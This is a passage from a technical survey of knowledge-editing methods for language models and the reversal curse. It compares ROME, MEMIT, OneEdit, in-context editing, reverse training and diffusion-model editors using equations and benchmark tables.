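The formula for a ROME edit suggests why BIRD failed on open questions. BIRD changes the new value, v\*, but the trigger strength at "England" depends only on the two names' keys and on C, the statistics of ordinary keys. The trigger strength is therefore the same as with ROME, and BIRD's objectives cannot raise it.

A search could in principle exploit a weak trigger, but this would probably swamp the forward edit. If "England" receives 2% of the installed vector, the vector would need a component fifty times as long as the useful push towards "Paris" to deliver that push there. The same component would arrive at full length at "Paris". This is a deduction from the formula. Ma and colleagues did not measure it, but it fits their scores.

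The paper's latest version, by Xu and colleagues, has a new title and no longer presents BIRD. It keeps only BIRD's running time, which is about 8 hours for 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2 7B, compared with about 6 hours for ROME.

### A second edit for the reverse fact

A more direct remedy is to make a separate edit for the reverse fact, with England as its subject. For ROME or MEMIT this is an ordinary forward edit, so it should work about as well as any other.

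Editing both directions leaves the model with two records that don't update each other. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pairs of edits, one in each direction. For example, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. After the second edit, a consistent model should no longer name Jacques as Marie's husband.

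With ROME on GPT-J, the second edit lowered the probability of the outdated answer by only 0.06% of its previous value. With MEMIT, it rose by about 1%. The edited model would still complete "Marie's husband is" with Jacques while outputting Maurice as Jacques's wife.

Li and colleagues also compared the probability of "Maurice" after the prompt about Jacques's wife with the probability of "Jacques" after the prompt about Marie's husband. With ROME, the newer fact had the higher probability in 56.8% of cases. This is close to the 50% we would expect if both edits had succeeded and neither had affected the other.

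The next test reversed the newer fact by asking for Maurice's husband. ROME and MEMIT both scored 0% on GPT-J because "Jacques" was never more probable as Maurice's husband than as Marie's. The test is demanding because the first edit had trained the model to answer "Jacques" for Marie, while no edit had used Maurice as its subject.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, cut the probability of the outdated answer by 97% on GPT-J, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that gradient updates are better at detecting a reverse edit. But the reversed form of the new fact was more probable than the outdated answer in only 4.2% of cases. This looks more like forgetting the old fact than learning the new one in both directions.

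### OneEdit

*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) automated the second edit using a knowledge graph, a database of fact triples. A small language model first converts the user's request into a triple. If the graph lists the relation as reversible, the system builds the reverse triple and checks both against the facts already in the graph. It then edits the target model with both triples, using an existing method such as MEMIT or GRACE. When a new fact contradicts an earlier edit, OneEdit can subtract that edit's stored weight change before making the new one. This addresses the leftover "Jacques" in the previous experiment.

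The team tested the system on false facts about American politicians and academics. These are the results for politicians:

| Model | Editing method | Reverse questions, method alone | Reverse questions, with OneEdit | Locality, method alone | Locality, with OneEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 58.1% | 95.7% | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-J | GRACE | 0.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 66.5% | 92.3% | 98.6% | 95.6% |
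| Qwen2-7B | GRACE | 0.0% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The scores for academics follow the same pattern. With MEMIT on GPT-J, for example, the reverse score rose from 66.5% to 98.7%, and locality fell from 99.7% to 93.3%.

The reverse edits may not account for the whole increase, because OneEdit also adds other triples from the surrounding graph, eight in this experiment, and the main comparison doesn't separate their effects. The GRACE rows give the clearest evidence. GRACE applies an edit only when the model's activation closely matches a stored one, and by itself it never answered a reverse question correctly. Its rise to 95% must come from the added triples, and the reverse triple is by far the most likely of these to match the question.

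The MEMIT baseline is harder to interpret because it scored 58.1% without any reverse edits, but 0.17% on BAKE with the same model. Zhang and colleagues report no score for the unedited model, so some of their reverse questions may have been easy to answer without an edit. Their table also appears to contain at least one error, since ROME has the same average on both models although its individual scores differ.

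OneEdit enters the reverse fact as its own edit, so the reverse question tests whether that edit worked. A score of 95% shows that models can hold both directions if someone enters both, which is useful, but it doesn't show that editing one direction also updates the other.

### What the second edit costs

Editing both directions requires a source for the reverse fact. The reverse is easy to state for capitals, but Jeon and colleagues warn that swapping A and B isn't always valid, because the inverse relation may need different words or may not follow at all. OneEdit depends on a graph that records which relations have inverses, and it does worse when the graph lacks the relevant facts or the small model extracts the wrong triple.

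Logical rules can also produce the list. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes RULE-KE, which mines rules from a large knowledge base, selects those that apply to an edit, and infers the related facts that should change with it. A rule that turns "capital of" into "has as its capital" would supply the reverse of every edit about a capital. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) argues that frameworks of this kind scale poorly and that formalizing their rules is laborious. Rules for inverse relations should be among the easier ones to write, since each involves only two entities, but someone still has to check the exceptions.

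Editing both directions also doubles the number of edits, so a thousand facts need two thousand. Even AlphaEdit lost more than 20 points of accuracy on neighbouring subjects after two thousand edits in sequence. Two edits per fact aren't always enough. After the Paris edit and its reverse, the model still completes "London is the capital of" with "England" and still answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris". Changing both answers would take further edits, and the original request doesn't specify what the new answers should be.

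The second edit also affects locality because it takes effect at "England" rather than "Paris", so it adds the same vector to questions about England's currency or its football team. Objects are often better known than their subjects. An edit that gives an obscure official a new country affects few other questions, while its reverse changes the model's response to the country's name. This may partly explain why locality fell when OneEdit used MEMIT, though the other added triples could also be responsible.

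Methods that protect common keys may also weaken such an edit. MEMIT applies q / (1 + q) of a single edit to its own subject, where q comes from MEMIT's update formula and is small when ordinary text heavily uses the directions of the subject's key. If q is 0.5, the subject receives 33% of the edit. AlphaEdit's projection could weaken the edit for the same reason. Editing at "England" could therefore be harder than editing at a rare name, although the high scores in the OneEdit experiment suggest that the problem is manageable for the entities it tested.

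### Many subjects for one object

Editing both directions causes the most problems for many-to-one relations. Suppose an editor changes the citizenship of fifty people to British. The forward edits use a different key for each person. The reverse edits all use the key for "Britain" and the same relation, so the prompt "Britain has as a citizen" has fifty competing answers.

MEMIT would average the fifty values, as it does with any batch of edits that share a key. MEMIT-Merge can't resolve this conflict, because it relies on different prompts for different answers and here the prompt is the same. Its search would minimise

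−Σⱼ log P(sⱼ | o\*, r⁻¹)

over all fifty subjects sⱼ. If their names start with different tokens, the lowest possible loss gives each name a probability of 1/50, or 2%. No choice of value can do better, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one.

*CollabEdit* (2024), which deals with several people editing one model, describes the same conflict between requests that share a subject and relation but name different objects. Some of these edits work poorly, so it proposes keeping one request by a fixed rule, such as first come, first served. This is reasonable when the requests contradict each other, but it would be a mistake for reversed many-to-one facts, because all fifty people can be British at once.

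Li and colleagues combine several correct answers to one prompt in a single MEMIT batch, a method they call Multi-Label Edit. They aim to limit the damage that edits do to related knowledge, but the idea suits reversed facts better than choosing one answer does. Giving each title half the probability is sensible when the answers are two novels by Kafka, but a question that asks for one name is the wrong way to retrieve a list of fifty citizens.

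### More recent editors

In published comparisons, newer editing methods still need a second edit for the reverse direction. RECT, a 2024 method that limits the size of weight changes, scored 0.27% on BAKE's reverse questions with LLaMA-3 8B, close to ROME's 0.24%. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, from October 2026, reports that published editors for autoregressive models gain less than three percentage points on reverse questions. Its own editor for diffusion models, Multi-View Edit, explicitly adds a reverse association with a key taken from the new object, much as a paired edit does.

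*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports edits that carried over to the reverse direction without a second edit, but in models trained from scratch on synthetic relational data. The approach can't repair an existing model that lacks the necessary structure.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

IKE, the in-context editing method tested on BAKE, puts the new fact in the prompt together with worked examples that it retrieves for their similarity to the question. It did far better on reverse questions than any method that stores the edit in the model or in an added memory. The best of those was WISE:

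| Model | WISE, reverse question | IKE, reverse question | IKE, reverse judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.12% | 38.14% | 68.94% |
| GPT-J | 4.72% | 35.83% | 67.54% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.12% | 45.79% | 76.45% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.08% | 51.78% | 76.83% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 2.99% | 53.96% | 75.17% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 8.96% | 48.17% | 74.21% |

IKE also raised the average probability of the new answer to reverse questions, which the weight edits failed to do. Xu and colleagues say that in-context learning helps the model understand the new fact deeply. A simpler explanation is that attention can copy "Paris" from the prompt.

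Even so, 51.78% is low for a question whose answer is in the prompt. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 could reverse a statement about an invented celebrity almost every time when the statement was in its prompt. BAKE's facts are about real entities, so the model also retrieves an answer from training that conflicts with the one in the prompt. If the prompt says that Paris is the capital of England, the early layers still retrieve London at "England". Berglund and colleagues also used different worked examples, which demonstrated the reversal itself, and this may account for some of the difference.

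The errors support the idea of competition. Xu and colleagues sorted LLaMA-3 8B's answers to the first 1,000 reverse questions and found that nearly half gave the new answer, while most of the rest gave the original one. For "Tainted Love", for example, IKE still produced the original songwriter, Ed Cobb, as ROME did. A smaller group of answers were unrelated to the question, such as "Air Canada Group" in reply to a question about a parent company. The team suggests that the added context sometimes causes such hallucinations.

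### Combining the prompt with a weight edit

Weight edits can also be combined with context in the prompt. Xu and colleagues edited LLaMA-3 8B with ROME, MEMIT and WISE, then asked the questions with and without relevant examples in the prompt. The examples significantly improved the reverse scores of ROME and MEMIT, but both remained below IKE, which uses an unedited model. There is no sign that the weight edits contributed to the reverse answers.

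The team's explanation is that changing the weights damages the model's ability to use context. The edit might also interfere in a narrower way. When the prompt states that Paris is the capital of England, the edited layer adds its vector at "Paris", and that vector promotes "England". Attention would then copy from a position that the edit has pushed away from "Paris", the word the model needs to produce. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by putting unedited facts in the prompt and asking the edited model to reverse them. If it did as well as the original model, general damage would be an unlikely cause.

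IKE's main weakness is that an edit lasts only while the fact is in the prompt. In a new conversation without it, the model again answers that the capital of England is London. The context window also limits how many facts and examples fit at once, so a system with thousands of edits would have to keep them in a separate store and retrieve the right one for each question. For reverse questions, though, such a store has an advantage over a weight edit. The sentence "Paris is the capital of England" contains both names, so a text search can find it from either one.

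## Training models so that facts and edits carry over to the reverse

A model can answer reverse questions without the fact in its prompt only if its training changes, and the simplest change is to the training text.

### Reversing the text

In reverse training, Golovneva and colleagues give the model every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The model still predicts from left to right, so in the backward copy it has to predict the subject after reading the object. For "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer", two of their methods would give:

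- Word reversal: "Pfeiffer Lee Mary of son the is Cruise Tom"
- Entity-preserving reversal: "Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise"

Another method cuts the text into random segments of up to k tokens and reverses the order of the segments, but not the tokens inside them.

As Kitouni and colleagues also found, names have to stay whole when the training text is reversed. The team trained small models on artificial pairs of names, showed them half of the facts in both directions, and tested the missing direction of the rest. Ordinary training scored 0%. Word reversal scored 95.8% on two-word names but only 2.0% on five-word names. Entity-preserving reversal, which keeps the words of each name in their original order, scored 100% at every length.

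The team also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. The scores on reverse questions were:

| Answer wanted | Ordinary training | Entity-preserving reversal | Random segments (k = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.0% | 89.7% | 99.0% |
| Description | 4.0% | 6.0% | 70.0% |

Entity-preserving reversal fails on descriptions because it scrambles the words inside them.

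Gains in pretraining were much smaller. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in both directions, and a standard model trained on two trillion in the usual order. When asked for a parent's celebrity child, the standard model answered correctly within ten attempts 3.9% of the time, and the best reverse-trained model did so 10.4% of the time.

Models trained on reversed text can also fail to recall a name unless they are given many details. Models trained on 100,000 invented biographies with entity-preserving reversal could name a person from six details 99% of the time, but never from a birth date alone. The name comes after all the details in a reversed biography, so the model apparently learns to produce it only from all of them together.

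### Reordering phrases

In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) first showed that models struggle with the order of the names rather than with the inverse relation. They trained LLaMA-7B on 1,513 pairs of celebrities and parents, using one wording for each model. A model trained on "A's father is B" answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 92.5% of the time, so it could switch from "father" to "child". But a model trained on "A is B's child" answered "Who is B's child?" correctly only 1.4% of the time, although the question repeats the relation word from training.

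Their remedy uses a second language model to split each sentence into phrases. During training, the phrases appear in their original order, in reverse or in random order, with equal probability. For the model trained on "A's father is B", scores on the four questions that start from B rose from 2–10% to about 95%. Scores on questions in the trained order usually fell only slightly, but for a model trained on "B is A's father" they fell from 94–99% to 85–92%.

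Splitting by meaning helps more with descriptions than with names. In a shorter training run on the invented celebrities, the model recovered names 96.7% of the time with fixed five-word chunks and 95.3% with phrases. For descriptions, the overlap with the right answer was 44 out of 100 with fixed chunks and 72 with phrases.

Both methods train the model on each fact in both orders, much as a paired edit writes a fact in both directions. A correct reverse answer therefore doesn't show that the model inferred it.

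### Letting a model write the reverse

Training data can state the reverse direction in ordinary sentences instead of reversed text, which isn't normal language. Models can reverse a statement that is in their prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used this ability by having a language model write out what follows from the training data. They added its inferences to the data before fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash.

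In one prompt, they give a model a single sentence and ask for rewordings and inferences. The prompt's worked examples include reversals, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In another prompt, they supply the whole training set and ask for the consequences of one document in it.

On the invented celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning scored near zero on reverse questions, while fine-tuning with the added inferences came close to 100%. The test was easier than producing a name unaided, because the correct name only had to be more probable than three wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than guessing, which would score 25%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model always gave higher probability to names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description.

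Ordinary fine-tuning failed on reversals with one exception, a dataset of 110 linked categories with made-up names, where it scored above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts give the model another way to infer the reverse. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the fact about wings may help it infer that eagles are birds.

An editor could use the same technique to obtain the reverse of an edit without a knowledge graph. Given the Paris edit, a model could write "England's capital is Paris" and then train on it.

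Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents may have worked better than AlphaEdit for a similar reason. Long documents about a fact probably mention its parts in more than one order. This explanation is a guess, because the task of using a baking temperature in an oven program doesn't test reverse recall.

### The Identity Bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, try to avoid training on any reversed facts. They add statements to the training data that map an entity to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they can change which weights the model learns.

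The theory concerns a one-layer transformer that gives equal attention to the subject and the relation. Its scores for the next token are

½Wz(s) + ½Wz(r)

where z(s) and z(r) are the vectors for the subject and relation, and W is the trained matrix. The vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband", and the vector for "name" is zero.

Many matrices fit the training data. The proof relies on an earlier result that gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. To see why this matters, consider a simplified case with one couple and scores of 1 for everything the model learns:

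| Score for | Given Alice | Given Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 (identity) | g (reverse) |
| Bob | 1 (forward) | 1 (identity) |

Training doesn't determine g. For a two-by-two matrix, the nuclear norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant:

√(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|)

The norm is √5, or about 2.24, when g = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when g = 1. The matrix is therefore simplest when Alice and Bob each point to both names, and terms shared by all couples determine which of the two names the model outputs. Without the identity statements, the diagonal entries can be zero, which makes the norm 1 + |g|. This is smallest at g = 0, so the model learns nothing in reverse.

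The proof covers any number of couples, and a small experiment with ten pairs was consistent with it. But the proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which a real model may not do.

For a real model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the team matched names at random to form 100 couples and trained on questions like these:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? (six copies) | Bob |
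| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob |

The model then answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 0% after training on the forward facts alone. Results were similar for a set of parents and children.

This success depends on several details. When the plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the second question, the model never learned the reverse and often gave "Bob" as the name of Bob's wife. This shortcut competes with the right answer in the other versions too. Accuracy was nearly 100% when names were single-token numbers, but 10% when names had three tokens. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. The best value gave 55%, and half that value gave 12%.

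The second question also makes the claim of avoiding reversed facts less impressive, because it trains the model to produce "Alice" as somebody's wife and leaves out only Bob's name. The model still has to infer the connection between Bob and "Alice's husband". But anyone who can write this question already knows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", and could just as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice".

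### Models that learned to reverse family relations

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can infer facts left out of its training data from many related ones. The researchers invented 1,000 families of ten people and wrote sentences such as "Ebony Scott Wall son Julian Scott Wall". The sentences use eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. The training text contains all 36 facts for half of the families, but omits the 12 facts about fathers and mothers for the other half. These omitted facts form the test. A model has to infer that Julian's mother is Ebony from facts in the opposite direction and from the pattern in the complete families.

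The team trained 27 transformers with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters, using ordinary next-token prediction. The models differed only in weight decay and random seed. All of them learned the training facts perfectly. Models with weight decay below 1.0 consistently failed the test. At higher values, some reached near-perfect accuracy and others still failed.

The names gave even the successful models some help. Everyone in a family shares a middle and last name, so the prompt about Julian already identifies the family, which has only three mothers. A model that ignored "Julian" could get a third of the answers right by guessing among them. Paris and England share no name that could help a model in this way.

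### One matrix for both directions

To find out what the successful models had learned, Kim and colleagues took the vectors at the last token of each person's name and tried to predict relations from them. They compared three formulas. One was the linear map from Hernandez and colleagues, which takes the subject's vector to the answer. Another adds a fixed vector to the subject, as BIRD assumes. The last is bilinear and gives each pair of people a score for a relation r:

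f(s, o) = sᵀM_r o

Here s and o are the two people's vectors, and M_r is a matrix for the relation. The team fitted M_r by regression so that the score would be close to 1 for true facts and 0 for false ones. They used 125 families to fit the matrices and another 125 to test them.

In a model that could reverse facts, the bilinear formula's accuracy peaked above 95%, in layers 6 to 9. The other two formulas stayed around or below one-third, the accuracy expected from guessing. In a model that couldn't reverse facts, none of the three worked well.

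A bilinear score can serve both directions because it is a single number, and transposing a number doesn't change it:

sᵀM o = (sᵀM o)ᵀ = oᵀMᵀs

The left side scores o as the answer for s. The right side scores s as the answer for o, using the transposed matrix Mᵀ. If every entity had its own coordinate, M would be a table of facts:

| | France | England |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| London | 0 | 1 |

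Reading along a row of the table gives a city's country, and reading down a column gives a country's capital. Transposing the table swaps rows and columns, so reversing a lookup doesn't require the unstable inverse that a linear map does.

Moving the 1 for Paris from France to England changes both readings. But the England column then contains a 1 for both Paris and London, so even a perfect bilinear record would need a further change to stop "London" from competing with "Paris".

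The paper's test of transposition uses the transposed matrix for "husband" to find wives and the one for "brother" to find sisters, and vice versa. Transposition worked well in the successful model. This result adds only limited evidence, because the formula uses the same vectors for people in both roles. If a matrix scores true husbands high and false ones low, its transpose must give the same scores to the matching wives. The test didn't cover fathers and mothers, since a parent's child may be a son or a daughter.

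The team also multiplied matrices to combine relations, for example to find a father as the husband of a mother. This worked too, although the paper prints the two matrices in the wrong order. Its score has the form sᵀMo, so the matrix for "mother" should come first.

These tests show that a researcher can read both directions from the vectors with one matrix, but not that the model computes its answers this way. Kim and colleagues suspect that attention heads perform the computation, because attention also multiplies pairs of vectors, but they did not test this.

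### An edit that spreads

Kim and colleagues then edited the models by giving a woman a different husband from the same family. For each edit they fine-tuned the MLP output matrix of one layer on the new fact alone, and repeated this for all 12 layers and 50 facts per model. They then checked whether:

- the new husband's wife was now the woman in the edit;
- her children had him as their father;
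- he had them as his son and daughter;
- unrelated facts had stayed the same.

The edit itself succeeded almost every time in both kinds of model. In models that could reverse facts, it also spread to the reverse fact and the facts about the children, and did less damage to unrelated facts. In the other models, it almost never spread.

A model's best score with the bilinear formula also predicted how far its edits spread, with an R² of 0.939. The models mostly either learned to reverse facts or did not, so the gap between the two groups could account for much of that figure. Something else about the successful models might also have caused both the higher scores and the wider spread. The best layers to edit were 1 to 4, earlier than the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest. The team suggests that an edit works best where the model is still building that structure.

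A change to one layer can affect a reverse question only if the question produces keys that overlap with those in the edit. The shared family name could provide some of this overlap, since "Scott Wall" appears in both prompts. But it can't be enough on its own, because the names were the same for the models that failed. Repeating the experiment with unrelated names would show how much the shared ones contribute.

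Two of the expected changes also depend on this artificial world. Children don't normally get a new father when their mother remarries, but in these families the mother's husband is always their father. The models learned this rule, which makes both changes correct.

### Whether this transfers to pretrained models

Kim and colleagues did not test pretrained models, and they doubt that such models encode all knowledge in one form. Their training data also has advantages over web text. It includes all the facts for half of the families, and it presents every family's facts in 1,000 different orders. A rare fact on the web may appear once, with little related information around it.

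BAKE's results suggest that edits to current models don't trigger such a structure, at least for the facts it tests, but some relations might still have one. Researchers could fit M_r to a pretrained model's vectors for countries and capitals, then check whether edits spread further for relations where the fit is good. A good fit wouldn't be enough by itself, since a model that has read a fact in both orders could keep two records and still fit the formula.

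### One record or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with a different kind of training. They put a copy with gaps before each complete sentence and trained the model to predict only the complete sentence. If a gap hides A, the model must predict A after seeing B. Without such gaps, reverse recall failed completely.

BERT-style training teaches a model to fill gaps using context on both sides. A model trained this way that never had to predict B couldn't produce B even in the forward direction, although B was visible in every example. Seeing a name as context evidently doesn't teach a model to produce it. The models also learned more than an association between two names. After learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, they never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than.

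The family experiment is consistent with the need to predict A, even though it omits the tested facts and uses ordinary training. Its models learn to produce the parents' names in other sentences. For example, "Cody Scott Wall wife Ebony Scott Wall" trains a model to predict "Ebony". Each training document also lists one family's facts in random order, so a model often has to predict "Ebony" soon after reading about Julian.

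The results still partly conflict. One of Coda-Forno and colleagues' datasets has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and training included both directions of all but 200 facts. The entities missing as answers in those 200 facts were therefore answers in many others, yet models trained in the ordinary way still scored near 0% on the missing direction. The family models may have succeeded because of their strong weight decay, the links between facts, the shared names, or some combination. Training on Coda-Forno and colleagues' data with different amounts of weight decay would help separate these explanations.

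The two papers' findings about storage also conflict less than they seem to. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for a consistent difference between the vectors for a fact and its reverse. The models in the family experiment might also fail that test, because adding a fixed vector worked only for husbands and wives, while the bilinear formula worked for every relation. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that their test could miss a more complicated connection.

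In the family models, editing one direction also changed the other, so the two directions must share some weights or representations that affect the answer. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not try such an edit on their own models, which learned both directions by filling gaps.

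## Diffusion language models, where either entity can be the key

In an autoregressive model, the vector at "Paris" can't include a relation that comes after it, and a training sentence that puts "Paris" before "England" doesn't train the model to predict "Paris" from "England". Masked diffusion language models have neither restriction. If one-way attention and one-way training are why edits fail on reverse questions, these models should behave differently.

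Researchers train a diffusion language model by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text, anywhere from none to all, and training the model to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. The model writes an answer by starting with a row of blanks, predicting every blank, filling in the ones it is most confident about, and repeating. Most experiments use LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained this way from scratch, or the 7-billion-parameter Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model.

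### Why the reversal curse weakens

Training on the sentence "Paris is the capital of England" can include having a diffusion model predict "Paris" from "___ is the capital of England". Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reverse recall fails without this kind of training. But a reverse question such as "The capital of England is ___" puts the blank after "England", and Jeon and colleagues set out to explain why training with the blank in one position helps when it is in another.

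Their explanation covers a model with a single attention layer. At a blank in position i, the score of token A is

score(A) = Σⱼ w(i, j) · Y(A, xⱼ)

Here w(i, j) is the attention weight from the blank to position j, and Y(A, B) measures how strongly a visible B supports the answer A. Most modern models use position only to compute the attention weights, so Y(A, B) is the same wherever B appears. A training step on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B) and lowers Y(C, B) for every other token C. The question "B is ___" then uses the same Y(A, B).

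In next-token training, a step on (Paris, England) did not change the scores after "England". Hiding "Paris" instead changes those scores, which the model uses to answer the reverse question.

The blank must also attend to "England" in both orders. For RoPE, a common way of encoding position, Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated on average. The proof relies on statistical assumptions that real models may not meet, so their experiment is more persuasive. They trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in which a lower-case letter came somewhere before its upper-case partner, then asked for the lower-case letter in the opposite order:

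| Training | How the model encodes position | Trained order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | As in GPT-2 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Masked | Added to the token vectors | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked | RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked | ALiBi, a distance-based bias on attention | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Adding position to the token vectors makes Y(A, B) depend on where B is, and most of the transfer disappears, as the theory predicts.

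Larger models show a similar gap. After fine-tuning on parent-to-child facts, the two diffusion models answered 48.3% and 50.0% of the reverse questions, while three autoregressive models scored between 0.5% and 15.9%. The facts concern real celebrities, so the models may have learned some answers before fine-tuning, but this applies to both kinds of model.

The theory explains how a model can reuse an association when the words change places. Jeon and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

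### Where the curse remains

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", and then on questions in the same direction. They also tested a remedy, which gives the paper its name:

| Question | Answer | LLaDA | LLaDA with DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% | 49.8% |
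| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% | 26.3% |

The second question runs in the trained direction, yet LLaDA did worse on it than on one of the reverse questions, so much of the failure here must come from the wording. Direction mattered far more for companies and their chief executives, where LLaDA scored 83.7% and 77.8% on two wordings in the trained direction and below 0.4% on both reverse wordings.

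He et al. attribute failures on reverse questions to three causes: the model assembles names incorrectly from pieces (such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn"), the training data runs in one direction, and too few examples connect a relation to its inverse. DiffER hides whole names at once and adds 200 reversed facts and 200 exercises on inverse relations. The gains on reverse questions are small, and some may come from the reversed facts, since the team drew them from the same 1,513 pairs.

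The second stage of training may be a bigger problem. It made 50 passes over the questions, compared with three over the statements in the first stage, and it always showed A and hid only B. LLaDA therefore got a lot of the one-way training that produces the reversal curse in other models. The experiment doesn't separate the two stages, so we can't tell how well masked training would have done alone.

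### Keys that combine an entity with a relation

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, a preprint from October 2026, adapts causal tracing to LLaDA. The clean input hides only the object, and the corrupted input also hides the subject. Restoring layers 0 to 8 at the subject's tokens recovered 93.6% of the lost probability. Attention in layer 0 alone recovered 23.8%, the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovered 78.1%, and the two together recovered 94.3%.

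The team then restricted which tokens the subject could attend to in layer 0. Attention to only the relation's words preserved 84% of that layer's effect, while attention within only the subject's name preserved 21%. The 84% has a standard error of about 18 points, but the relation still clearly matters most in this layer. Both percentages are shares of layer 0's contribution to the recovery, not of recall as a whole.

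The key at "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of ___" therefore represents Paris together with "capital of", and the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 use this combined key to look up the fact. In autoregressive models, the lookup at the name happens without the relation. When the team hid the subject instead of the object, the same pattern appeared at the object, so "England" can also serve as a key. Dream gave similar results when the object was hidden.

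Another experiment with Dream tests directly whether an entity's vector contains the relation. The team wrote four cards per entity, each stating one fact, and used the vector at the entity's name in a question to choose a card. This method selected the right one of the four 54.3% of the time. When the team removed what layer 0 had copied into the vector from the relation's words, accuracy fell to 27.1%, about chance, though the vector still identified the entity every time. When they substituted the contribution of a different relation, the method selected that relation's card 56.4% of the time, up from 14.9%. This is good evidence that the vector carries the relation, but choosing cards is a different task from recalling a fact.

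In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) report that the early MLP site disappears in LLaDA. They found the strongest effects in the residual stream at layers 8 to 19, and only small ones in the MLPs. But they averaged over just eight facts and restored one layer at a time, which could easily have missed a lookup that spans several layers. Single MLP layers have little effect in GPT-2 XL either, and none exceeded about 3% in the other LLaDA experiment.

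*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, by Park and Jo, supports the early site. They restored several layers together and found strong MLP effects at the last subject token in both LLaDA and Dream, though weaker and more spread out than in comparable autoregressive models. Edits worked best at this token but also worked well at the first token of the name. This makes sense because, with two-way attention, even the first token can attend to the whole name and the relation.

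### Editing from both ends

If the key depends on the relation's wording, a key taken from one sentence may match a rewording poorly. The editor in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Multi-View Edit, therefore derives many incomplete versions, or views, from a single sentence. For the Paris edit, it works like this:

1. The forward views hide the object, as in "Paris is the capital of ___", and the target is "England". Fourteen of them vary the surrounding text. Six more also hide 40% or 70% of the relation's tokens.
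2. The reverse views put "England" in the sentence and hide the subject, as in "___ is the capital of England", and the target is "Paris". Some of these also hide part of the relation.
3. For each direction, the editor searches for one value that gives the right answer in all the views. It minimises the average of −log P(answer | view), plus a penalty for moving far from the old value.
4. It averages the keys over the views, at "Paris" for the forward direction and at "England" for the reverse.
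5. It writes both key-value pairs into the MLP in layer 7, using ROME's formula with C estimated from randomly masked text.

The team tested each part on BAKE. An open reverse question counted as correct if the new subject was more probable than the old one:

| Edit | LLaDA, reverse question | LLaDA, reverse judgment | Dream, reverse question | Dream, reverse judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35% | 30.59% | 20.26% | 18.15% |
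| Forward only | 22.52% | 38.88% | 20.13% | 32.13% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.03% | 41.03% | 72.97% | 44.12% |
| Both, with all views | 63.24% | 55.60% | 83.57% | 55.75% |

A forward edit alone did not improve answers to the open reverse questions. Two-way attention lets "England" act as a key, but a forward edit stores no new value under that key. This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' theory that the transfer begins with an exercise that has A as its target. A forward edit has only "England" as its target, and the reverse views add the exercise that has A as its target.

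The views that hide part of the relation added another 21 points for LLaDA and 11 for Dream. To check whether the number of views mattered, the team removed six of the views that only vary the context. LLaDA still scored 63.81%, so the gain came from the kind of view.

Like OneEdit, Multi-View Edit needs a second edit for the reverse fact, but that edit can reuse the original sentence with a different part hidden. Someone still has to check that the relation allows only one answer.

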